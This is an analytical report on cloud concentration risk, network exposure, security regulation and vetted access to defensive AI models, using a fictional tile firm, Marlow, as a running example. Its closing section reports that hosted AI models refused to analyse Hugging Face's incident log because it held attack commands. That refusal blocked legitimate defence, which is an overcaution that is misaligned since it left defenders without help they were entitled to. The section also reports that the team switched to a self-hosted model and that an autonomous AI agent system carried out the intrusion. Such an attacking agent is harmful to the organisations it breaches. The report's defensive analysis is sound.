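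The group had obtained one of the signing keys Microsoft uses to mark access tokens as genuine. An access token is a digital pass showing that a user has logged in, and is unrelated to the tokens of text that AI models process. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it work for organisations too. With the key and this flaw, the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The 22 organisations were therefore only the ones whose mail the spies wanted, and a less selective attacker could have reached far more.

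In this case a customer noticed the intrusion before the provider did, although a provider can watch many customers at once. The US State Department spotted unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and the next day got alerts from a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked. It recommended that providers include such logs at no extra charge. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had got the key.

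The Canvas breach reached far more organisations, around 9,000 educational institutions worldwide, including about 160 in British higher education, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The attackers got in through Free-For-Teacher accounts, a free version of Canvas that people commonly use outside their institution's control, according to Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), so a university could lose data even if it managed its own accounts well. Instructure detected the intrusion on 29 April, but the same attackers returned through a second flaw on 7 May and displayed a message on about 330 institutions' login pages.

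The loss per institution seems to have been modest. Instructure found no evidence that the attackers took passwords or financial information, though they did get names, email addresses and messages. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades incidents by cost and reach, found that the breach fell below its lowest category, which starts at £10 million. That is an average of less than £62,500 per affected British institution. The centre said most of the cost came from responding to the breach, and it found no sign that the attackers had moved into institutions' own systems. This is some evidence against the worry that mass breaches cost each victim several times as much, though data theft usually disrupts victims less than an outage lasting weeks.

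The count of victims may also be too high. The University of Puget Sound (2026) first told staff and students that it was among more than 8,000 affected institutions, then learned from Instructure that its data was not involved.

A month later, ShinyHunters, the group that had claimed the Canvas attack, broke into more than 100 organisations through a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft. Two-thirds of them were universities. Oracle had not yet released a patch, Constantin (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters breached 100+ companies through an unpatched Oracle PeopleSoft zero-day*. Customers generally run PeopleSoft themselves. On these early counts, the breach of Canvas, a hosted service, reached up to 90 times as many organisations. But universities use PeopleSoft for payroll and student records, so each PeopleSoft victim may have had more to lose.

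The full extent of two later breaches is unclear. *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Paganini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that intruders had got into the US Air Force's shared cloud platform. Nobody had publicly identified the attackers or what they took. The incident had also blocked updates, which weakens the case for sharing a platform if fast updating is one of the reasons to do so. In December attackers disrupted Acquia, which hosts websites for other organisations, and took configuration data from its customers' environments. *Acquia Data Breach Puts Customer Credentials at Risk* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Acquia told customers to replace any passwords and keys they had stored there, which only the customers could do.

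### When the customer's login is stolen

Attackers can also get into a hosted service without breaching the provider. In 2024 criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses. Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that their data might be exposed, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). The criminals logged in with genuine customer passwords, which malware had collected from infected computers outside Snowflake. Some of the passwords were several years old, according to CyberScoop. Mandiant found no evidence that the thefts came from a breach of Snowflake's own systems, SecurityWeek reports.

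If 20 of the 1,000 firms in the example leave an old password in use without requiring a second proof of identity, attackers can enter 20 accounts, whether those accounts are on one provider's machines or on 20 separate servers. Neither moving to a hosted service nor patching faster lowers that number.

Criminals with a large collection of stolen passwords can try them all against one well-known hosted service, which is easier than finding each firm's private server. But a provider can also change the rules for all its customers. After the thefts, Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require two-factor authentication. The maker of Marlow's self-hosted mail software could add two-factor authentication too, but Marlow would still have to install and enable it.

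### When one service holds the keys to another

Companies often let one hosted service read data in another. Salesloft offered an AI chat agent called Drift that customers could connect to Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. In August 2025 attackers stole Drift's access tokens and used them to take data from Salesforce customers. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The thefts ran for about ten days, CyberScoop reported.

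The attackers didn't need to break into Salesforce or know any customer's password. They searched the stolen data for keys and passwords to other systems. Salesloft first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but Google later found that the theft also affected other Drift connections, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

Something similar happened in June 2026 to Klue, a Canadian company whose software gathers information about its customers' competitors. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) describes how an intruder used Klue's connections to reach customers' sales data in Salesforce and other services. The customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium. A firm could therefore lose data through a small provider even if it chose its main one carefully.

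| Breach | What the attackers used | Organisations affected | What a careful customer could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Microsoft's signing key and a second flaw | 22 | Very little |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Customers' stolen passwords | about 165 notified | Change old passwords and add a second proof of identity |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Access tokens held by a connected service | over 700 possibly | Connect fewer services, or give them less access |
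| Canvas, 2026 | The provider's free accounts | about 9,000 thought affected | Very little, except store less there |

These totals can't be ranked fairly because they mix organisations that lost data with organisations that may have. The first three breaches happened before any AI model could finish AISI's simulated network attack, so they show how far damage spreads through shared services but not how much cheap inference adds to it.

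### Outages

A supplier's mistake can cause a widespread outage without any attack. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The computers belonged to customers, many of whom hosted their own software, but they shared a supplier that could change all of them at once. The same ability lets a provider patch quickly.

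Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage on 20 October 2025. A fault in an automated system erased the internet address of one of its database services in northern Virginia. Other Amazon services relied on that service, so the disruption spread to apps, banks and government websites, some outside the United States. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore normal service.

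Keeping records with a second provider protects against outages but increases the risk of theft. Suppose Marlow keeps its records with two providers, each of which is down for 15 hours a year at random times. Both would be down together for about a minute and a half a year, on average. But if each provider also has a 0.5% chance of a breach, using both nearly doubles the chance that somebody steals the records, because there are two copies to steal. An outage also ends, whereas nobody can be sure of getting stolen data back. The Cyber Monitoring Centre warns that criminals' promises to delete data are unreliable, even when they offer apparent proof.

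Self-hosting doesn't prevent outages, and Marlow's own server might fail more often than Amazon's. But it would usually fail on a different day from the systems of Marlow's bank and suppliers, so Marlow could still take payments and order clay.

### The monoculture argument

People worried about shared failure before cloud computing existed. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors, including Schneier, compared the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows to a monoculture, a region planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. They warned that because nearly all computers ran the same system, an attack could use a single flaw to spread through them. They also argued that Microsoft made it hard to switch to other products by tying its own closely together. Among other remedies, they suggested limiting any one operating system to half the computers in a government or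 critical industry.

Cheap inference weakens part of the argument for software diversity. If 1,000 firms use ten different mail programs, an attacker has to find ten flaws to reach them all. That was a serious obstacle when each flaw took a specialist weeks to find. Mythos Preview's exploits for already patched Windows flaws cost about $2,000 each, so ten at that price would cost about $20,000. Each mail program would also have about a tenth as many users who might share the cost of checking it. Diversity still limits how many firms one mistake can affect, even if it no longer costs attackers much to overcome.

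Concentration can also make repairs easier, as it did when Microsoft's work on Windows helped to end the worm years.

Defenders of hosted services reply that a large provider can limit the damage from a faulty update or an intrusion by dividing its customers into isolated groups, often called cells. Each group has its own machines and data, and the provider releases updates to one group at a time. If a provider splits 1,000 customers into 20 groups of 50, a faulty update that it catches in the first group disrupts only 50 customers. An intruder in one group should also find it hard to reach another. CrowdStrike released its faulty update to all customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages.

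But staged releases take time, and attackers now move quickly. Suppose the provider updates one group on the first day, two on the second, four on the third, eight on the fourth and the last five on the fifth. Attackers who need two days to turn the fix into an exploit could attack on the third day, when 13 of the 20 groups, or 650 customers, would still be unpatched after that day's updates. The provider can shorten the stages for an urgent security fix, but it then has less time to notice a mistake.

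Isolating groups of customers also protects them only against failures inside a group. Microsoft's signing key worked across the whole of Exchange Online, so separate machines would not have contained the intruders. In Amazon's outage, services in other regions failed if they relied on functions run from northern Virginia. Suppose each of the 20 groups has an independent 0.5% chance of a breach each year, and the login system they share has a 0.1% chance. The average would then be 6 victims a year, slightly more than the single provider's 5, but a breach of all 1,000 customers would happen about one year in 1,000 instead of one in 200. Safety therefore depends mostly on the shared login system, which customers usually can't inspect.

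### Providers in other countries

Many customers also rely on providers that are subject to another country's laws. After the Canvas breach, the Cyber Monitoring Centre advised British universities to assess the legal and practical limits of relying on overseas companies. British universities affected by the breach depended on an American company to investigate it, and on American authorities to put pressure on that company.

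Those authorities may lack the means. Michael Klein, who coordinated the American states' response to the Canvas breach, described feeling like "one person holding together a sector", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place*. The institute, where Klein works, blames a lack of federal capacity and authority. The review board that examined Exchange Online could have investigated such a breach, but the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Organisations in Britain and elsewhere that were victims of the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion had learned much of what went wrong from that board.

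A foreign government can also demand data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order American providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French consent.

A domestic provider avoids these problems but may be smaller, with less money for security and fewer customers to learn about attacks from. Governments that want independence and a large provider's speed may have to pay for both.

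### What regulators require

Financial regulators worry that one provider's failure could stop many banks at once. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. They must also assess whether they rely too heavily on any one supplier and plan how they would leave it.

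The act also gives supervisors direct oversight of the most important providers. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 companies as critical, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A critical provider based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there. Supervisors can inspect critical providers and recommend changes to them. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover every day for up to six months.

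Supervisors can't fine a provider simply for rejecting a recommendation, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That threat is credible only if the banks have prepared well enough to switch providers without harming their own customers.

Britain has a similar scheme, whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which providers are critical to the financial system, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators can then require them to test their resilience and report serious incidents.

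Another European law, the NIS2 Directive, covers cloud providers regardless of their customers' industry. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Early reports can be wrong, and the directive requires a final one later. After the Exchange Online intrusion, Microsoft published a mistaken account of the cause in September 2023 and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the review board.

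None of these rules caps a provider's share of customers, the kind of limit Geer and his co-authors suggested for operating systems. They require providers to prepare for failures and report them, and financial firms to plan for them. Marlow Tiles isn't a financial firm, so DORA doesn't require it to plan how it would leave a provider, and no regulator checks whether it could. It benefits from the rules for financial firms only if its email provider also serves such firms, or rents computers from a company that does.

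## Does taking systems off the public internet help?

Marlow Tiles can also lower its risk without handing its software to a provider, by taking that software off the public internet. If strangers can't send anything to the payroll database, they can't use a flaw in it, even one that Marlow hasn't patched. But staff still need access, and attackers can target whatever system provides it.

### What internal-only means in practice

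Marlow could put a login gateway in front of each application. The gateway passes nothing on until it has verified the user's identity, and then connects them only to the applications they have permission to use. A stranger can reach only the gateway. Most of the work is administrative, because somebody has to connect every application to the gateway and keep the list of permissions up to date. Old programs may not work with it.

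A corporate VPN controls access to the network rather than to each application. An employee's laptop makes an encrypted connection to a device at the edge of Marlow's network and then works as if it were in the office. This works for nearly any program, but many firms let a connected laptop reach most of the network. An attacker with a stolen login or control of the edge device can then reach just as much.

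Full isolation means having no connection to the internet, which might suit the computer that controls Marlow's kiln. Remote attackers can't reach an isolated system directly, but engineers have to come to the site, and someone has to carry in each update by hand. Isolation therefore tends to lengthen patch lag, which matters if someone brings in an infected laptop or memory stick.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Marlow has ten programs open to the internet, each with a 1% chance a year of letting an intruder in. Separately, there is a 5% chance a year that an intruder gets in through a deceptive message or a stolen login.

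| Arrangement | Yearly chance of entry from the internet side | Yearly chance of entry by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Ten programs open to the internet | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| All ten behind a well-kept VPN device (2% risk) | 2% | 6.9% |
| All ten behind a neglected VPN device (10% risk) | 10% | 14.5% |
| All ten fully isolated | 0% | at most 5% |

A well-maintained VPN device halves the total risk, but a neglected one leaves Marlow slightly worse off. The table also counts every break-in equally, which makes the VPN look safer than it is. An intruder who takes over the VPN device may reach all ten programs, while one who breaks into a single open program may get no further.

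### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC's post of 1 December prioritised the edge, the systems an organisation connects directly to the internet. According to KBY Technologies, the agency tells organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, and suggests identity checks or a VPN for many of the systems that do. For whatever stays exposed, the agency asks organisations whether they know it is there, maintain it fast enough, can spot suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it.

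The NCSC wants organisations to patch exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)", but few do, judging by Qualys's figures. Taking systems off the public internet makes the target more realistic, because Marlow's administrator might be able to patch one exposed device on the day a fix appears, but not ten programs.

The agency's advice on legacy systems is stricter. It says an organisation that can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside. Earlier in 2026, The Record reported a milder NCSC warning that some old technology might no longer be viable if nobody could secure it. The rest of the December advice covers the whole organisation: tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and passkeys, which are logins stored on a device so that staff have no password to give away.

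None of this is new, as the NCSC acknowledges, but there is now a deadline, because the agency expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027. Its November report on AI-assisted attacks also gave a reason to start with forgotten systems. Attackers were using AI to find old websites, default passwords and open logins, according to *AI attack tools are finding forgotten systems in minutes*, by fromIT, a British firm that sells security services. An organisation can take an old website offline without first identifying its flaws.

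NCSC New Zealand says administrators' login pages, legacy systems and industrial equipment are the most urgent to take off the public internet. It also tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in anyway.

### Are organisations withdrawing?

The company Censys scans the whole internet and counts the systems that respond. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that the number of internet addresses exposing AI-related software rose 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a tool that connects AI agents to other services and stores the logins for those services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76% ran a version with at least one critical flaw.

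New software can become exposed on the public internet within weeks. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April.

An early summary from Censys (2026) gave higher totals, rising from about 183,000 to 294,000, so the exact number is uncertain. Both counts grew by just over 60%. But a scan can't count the installations that people have hidden. If the total number of installations doubled while the number exposed rose by 63%, the exposed share would have fallen.

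The number of exposed industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and factory lines, is changing much more slowly. Censys counted about 129,000 in 2024 and 134,000 in early 2026, a 4% rise, after removing some that were probably not real devices. Bitsight, another security company, used its own method and found about 170,000 a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). Bitsight had projected a rise to 200,000, which didn't happen.

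Many owners may never learn that their equipment is exposed. About 70% of the exposed industrial systems are on consumer and mobile networks, often behind a mobile modem at a remote site, and the public records for their addresses list the phone company, not the owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that a researcher who finds a vulnerable pump therefore has nobody to warn. In July, American authorities reported attacks on exposed water-system controllers in at least seven states. The attackers locked operators out, and some places had to tell residents to boil their water. CISA warned that the modems might be missing from the operators' records.

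Owners of old business software rarely upgraded either. Censys followed four products, including SharePoint Server, from January 2024 to May 2026, and the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Censys thinks many of these servers are abandoned. Owners of exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, upgraded 5% to 9% of them a month, and announcements of flaws changed that rate little. If no server was upgraded twice, upgrading half of them would take about six to ten months, compared with the NCSC's target of hours.

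Attacks seem to prompt owners to act more than announcements do. Owners of servers running Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded about 1.9% of them a month until CISA listed two critical flaws as exploited and a ransomware gang claimed attacks. By January 2025, owners had upgraded 63% of the servers that Censys saw again.

Some kinds of systems are now less exposed to the public internet. Hosts offering FTP, an old way of transferring files, dropped from over 10.1 million in 2024 to about 5.9 million in April 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026). Europe's share of exposed industrial systems fell from 36.5% to 32%, or about 4,000 fewer systems. Censys suggests that European rules such as the NIS2 Directive may have contributed, but says its data can't establish that.

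The counts end between early 2026 and July, before the NCSC's December post, so they can't show whether anyone followed it. They do show that organisations were not already taking systems off the public internet in large numbers, and that the newest software was being put online faster than most old software was being taken offline.

### Attacks on VPN devices and firewalls

VPN devices have to face the internet to work, so attackers can probe them at any time. In October 2026 the security company Volexity discovered intruders using Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product, as a hidden foothold in their victims' networks. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA to federal agencies* that the intruders combined three flaws that had no fix, and stole logins. Even a customer who patched within hours would therefore have been exposed. Volexity interrupted the operation before its purpose was clear, but judged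 with high confidence that the intruders were preparing to move deeper into the networks.

A month earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to fix exploited flaws in products from Cisco, Citrix and Fortinet, which all sell networking or remote-access equipment (The Hacker News, *CISA Flags Exploited Cisco, Citrix, Fortinet Flaws*, 2026). In a 2025 emergency order, CISA told agencies to account for all their Cisco firewalls of certain types, check them for intruders and disconnect the unsupported ones. According to the training company SANS, CISA says attackers target such devices because they reach far into a network and connect to the systems that manage identities.

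These cases show that the devices are worth attacking, but not how often a typical one is breached. The insurance claims described earlier suggest that some of them carry higher risk, though, as noted there, the firms that choose them may differ from other firms in ways that affect the result. For a firm with many old programs, putting them behind one VPN device may still be safer than leaving them all exposed, because the firm then has one thing to watch and patch, but only if someone watches it.

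### Ways round the boundary

Taking applications off the public internet helps only against attackers who would have come in through them. About a quarter of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated began that way, and nearly as many began with phishing. Doing this for every application would have prevented at most that quarter, and fewer if some attackers had switched to another route.

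Attackers can also get around the network boundary by compromising a supplier. Salesforce customers lost data through Drift, and a VPN in front of their own systems would not have prevented it.

The Zero Energy test prompted the NCSC's post, but it is weak evidence for securing the network edge first. A setup mistake gave the models a foothold in the network, so their results mostly reflect what they could do from inside it. The NCSC's order of priorities is still defensible, because an organisation can usually close an unnecessary entry point faster than it can rebuild its whole network. The autumn's attacks on forgotten systems support that order better than the test does.

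If each application has a separate login, an intruder who has reached a showroom computer at Marlow still has to get past the payroll gateway, whereas with only a VPN at the edge, the intruder may already be on the same network as payroll. Internal barriers didn't stop the Astra models, but even the faster one usually needed about 15 hours, and the NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. Those hours would help Marlow only if someone responded to alarms at night.

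### What the rules require

The American government has the most specific rules on ageing edge devices. In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with devices whose makers no longer supply security updates, including firewalls, routers and VPN gateways. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the timetable:

| Time after the order | What agencies must have done |
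|---|---|
| 3 months | Listed their devices that appear on CISA's list of unsupported products |
| 12 months | Replaced those whose support had already ended |
| 18 months | Removed all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months | Set up a continuous search for devices nearing the end of support |

CISA can't fine an agency that misses a deadline, though it tracks progress with the White House budget office. The order also covers services that companies host on an agency's behalf, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. It doesn't bind anyone else, so Marlow could legally keep a ten-year-old firewall. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (CISA, FBI and NCSC, 2026) urges other organisations to follow the order voluntarily.

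A second order, from June, bases patching deadlines partly on exposure. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, lists four factors that set each deadline: whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must patch within three days and also check for intruders, because a patch rarely removes one who is already there. All the deadlines will be binding from about 7 December 2026.

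Under this rule, an agency that takes a system off the public internet can earn more time to patch it. The extra time is sensible if the system really is unreachable, but the rule also gives agencies a reason to label systems internal without checking. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who would make sure that agencies do real risk assessments, given the cuts to CISA's staff and budget. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors found agencies hadn't taken the security steps already required of them for industrial equipment.

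### Systems that have to stay public

Marlow's online shop is useful only if strangers can open it, as is a council's benefits form, a hospital's booking page or a discussion site. Marlow's staff could read their mail behind a company login, but the mail server still has to accept messages from anyone.

Owners of public systems can take parts of them off the internet. Marlow can leave the shop's product pages open and hide the page where staff change prices. New Zealand's advice puts this kind of administrators' login first. Requiring customers to register protects much less, because an attacker can register too. The intruders at Canvas got in through its free accounts.

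Patch speed matters most for systems that must stay public, so those are the best candidates for hosted services. Marlow might reasonably use hosted services for its shop and email and keep payroll on a closed network. If it moved payroll to a hosted provider too, it would no longer need a VPN device or an administrator to patch it. But anyone could then try passwords on the payroll login page, unless Marlow or the provider restricted who could reach it.

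Hosting also hides some edge devices from the customer without removing them. After flaws were found in widely used F5 network equipment in October 2025, FedRAMP (2025), the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, asked providers to check whether they had affected devices. A private customer would have had to ask its provider the same question and trust the answer. Old services can also keep running on rented machines. Censys found many FTP servers at shared hosting companies that were running only because they were on by default.

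Login gateways often depend on a hosted service themselves, because many firms rent the system that checks staff identities. If that provider went down, Marlow's staff could lose access to every application behind the gateway, including payroll on Marlow's own server. A thief who stole the provider's signing keys, as the spies stole Microsoft's in 2023, might be able to get into all of those applications.

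## Who gets the strongest defensive AI?

Marlow Tiles depends on its suppliers to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Since April 2026, the companies that make the best AI models for finding such flaws have been choosing which suppliers may use them, and the American government now has a say too.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Nearly all the launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* are large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two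 open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security, which brought the total to $139 million, only about 3% of it cash. Credits pay for model use, but maintainers were already short of time, and donations can pay people to check and repair code. Some of the August credits are for writing and testing patches, so they can help with part of that work.

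In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This way of choosing favours organisations that make shared software over those that use it. Marlow would never qualify, but the maker of its mail software might, and Marlow would then get the fixes as ordinary updates.

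Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be about one in a thousand of that group, even if it numbers only 200,000.

### How defenders qualify

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class model. It blocks some high-risk security requests and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to look for flaws in their own code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts. The safeguards may interrupt other work, such as analysing malicious software or checking whether an attacker could really use a flaw, and defenders who need to do that work have to apply for access.

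Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak have broadly similar terms:

| Term | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Blue and Red |
| Individuals | Defense Access only, on a paid plan | Blue only, with an identity check and a physical security key |
| Strongest general models | Mythos-class models at every level | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for Red only |
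| Hardest admission | Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every organisation with the US government | Red, for approved organisations only, with a further approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |
| Work for customers | Possible for managed services that Anthropic approves; not yet open for products | Not allowed, except through a separate partner programme |

Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven working days. It may turn away applicants whose identity it can't confirm, whose main business isn't cyber defence, or who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether someone could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it can withdraw approval later. OpenAI warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission.

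Access to the strongest defensive AI now depends less on price than on approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Individual volunteers can apply for access, which they could not do under Glasswing.

Marlow has no security staff to put forward for approval, but it could hire an approved firm. Under Anthropic's terms for managed services, the firm's own employees run the model on Marlow's systems, and Marlow receives only the finished report or repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this arrangement on the grounds that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, which someone who receives only a patch or an alert can't do. Since August, Anthropic's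 own scanning product for large customers has used Mythos on the same principle.

Anthropic is also working with selected partners to build Mythos into their security products. In October it was still not accepting applications from other companies, so a new firm with a better scanner may have to wait while established rivals sell theirs. Axios describes this as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

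### The government steps in

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The government can also help developers choose the trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

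Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, use its Mythos or Fable models. To comply, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, including Americans.

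*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government acted amid fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the two sides also disagreed about a perceived weakness in the model's safeguards. Within days, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that security companies were complaining about losing the models. According to Tech Policy Press, security leaders organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, asked the administration in an open letter to reverse course.

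The government first let Anthropic supply a few named partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations. Defenders had been without the models for up to 19 days, while attackers using open-weight models kept their access.

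The dispute also affected OpenAI. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank often opposes the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that Congress never gave the president this power and that the rules are secret.

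The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, the critic Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A company outside the United States that builds its defences on these models therefore can't tell when it might lose access to them.

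### The case for a head start

The argument for restricting access to the strongest models is that defenders should get to search for vulnerabilities first. If they search with a stronger model than attackers have, attackers are left with far fewer zero-days. In August, OpenAI gave a similar reason for expanding Daybreak, saying it wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers could use offensive AI on a large scale.

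Restricting access also disadvantages outsiders less when the chosen partners make widely used software. Firefox users benefited from Mozilla's fixes without needing access to Mythos, but no such partner will check Marlow's own settings.

The benefit of the head start depends on how long it lasts. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had safeguards, matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones within weeks. Open-weight models take longer to catch up, and AISI estimates their lag at four to seven months.

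Defenders have made more progress finding flaws than fixing them during their head start. By November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Most of the rest were still private, so the delay didn't reveal them to attackers. But an attacker with an equally good model could find many of them independently, and the head start will have helped little with any flaws still unfixed when attackers get such a model.

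### Who loses by it?

Other countries have the strongest complaint. The June order came ten days after Anthropic announced new partners in more than 15 countries, and it made no exception for them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that foreign organisations now have to choose between American models they could lose access to at any time and domestic or open-source ones. The open ones come largely from China and are somewhat less capable than the best models. Anthropic's top level of access doesn't solve this problem, because the US government takes part in every review.

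Critics in the United States also worry about concentration. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns against drawing the wrong lesson from Mythos and leaving AI in fewer hands. Access rules can concentrate AI even if the AI companies choose fairly who gets access, because large firms can more easily prove who they are, meet the security conditions and wait for an answer.

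Small firms have probably lost less from restricted access than this debate implies. The attackers the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 used forgotten systems, default passwords and flaws that already had fixes. Marlow doesn't need Mythos to remove an old website. Public models can also review ordinary code, and curl's experience suggests that the restricted model adds little on a well-checked program. Those who lose most are incident responders, independent researchers and others whose legitimate work looks like an attack, and the maintainers of obscure programs that nobody has searched yet.

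One company's restrictions also don't apply to another company's models. A developer that publishes its model's files can't vet the users, so it has to build any limits into the model.

### When the safeguards stopped the defenders

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, discovered an intrusion in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days, an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, which spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring detected it, and the security team then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done.

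The team first gave the log to frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers and finished in hours work that it said would usually take days. According to Fortune (2026), the use of a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack.

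The log mentioned credentials that the intruder had touched, and running the model in-house also kept those inside the company. Vetted access to a hosted model wouldn't do this, since Anthropic by default keeps what customers send to its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

The case is good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate defence at a bad moment, but it is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models. The company recommended that defenders have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an incident, and said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

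Vetting might now solve part of the problem. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue the following month, and its permitted uses include incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic extended its own programme in October. A team that already had approval might be able to complete a similar investigation on a hosted model, but one that applied on the first day of a break-in could still be waiting a week later. Approval also doesn't help if the provider has an outage or receives an order like the one in June.

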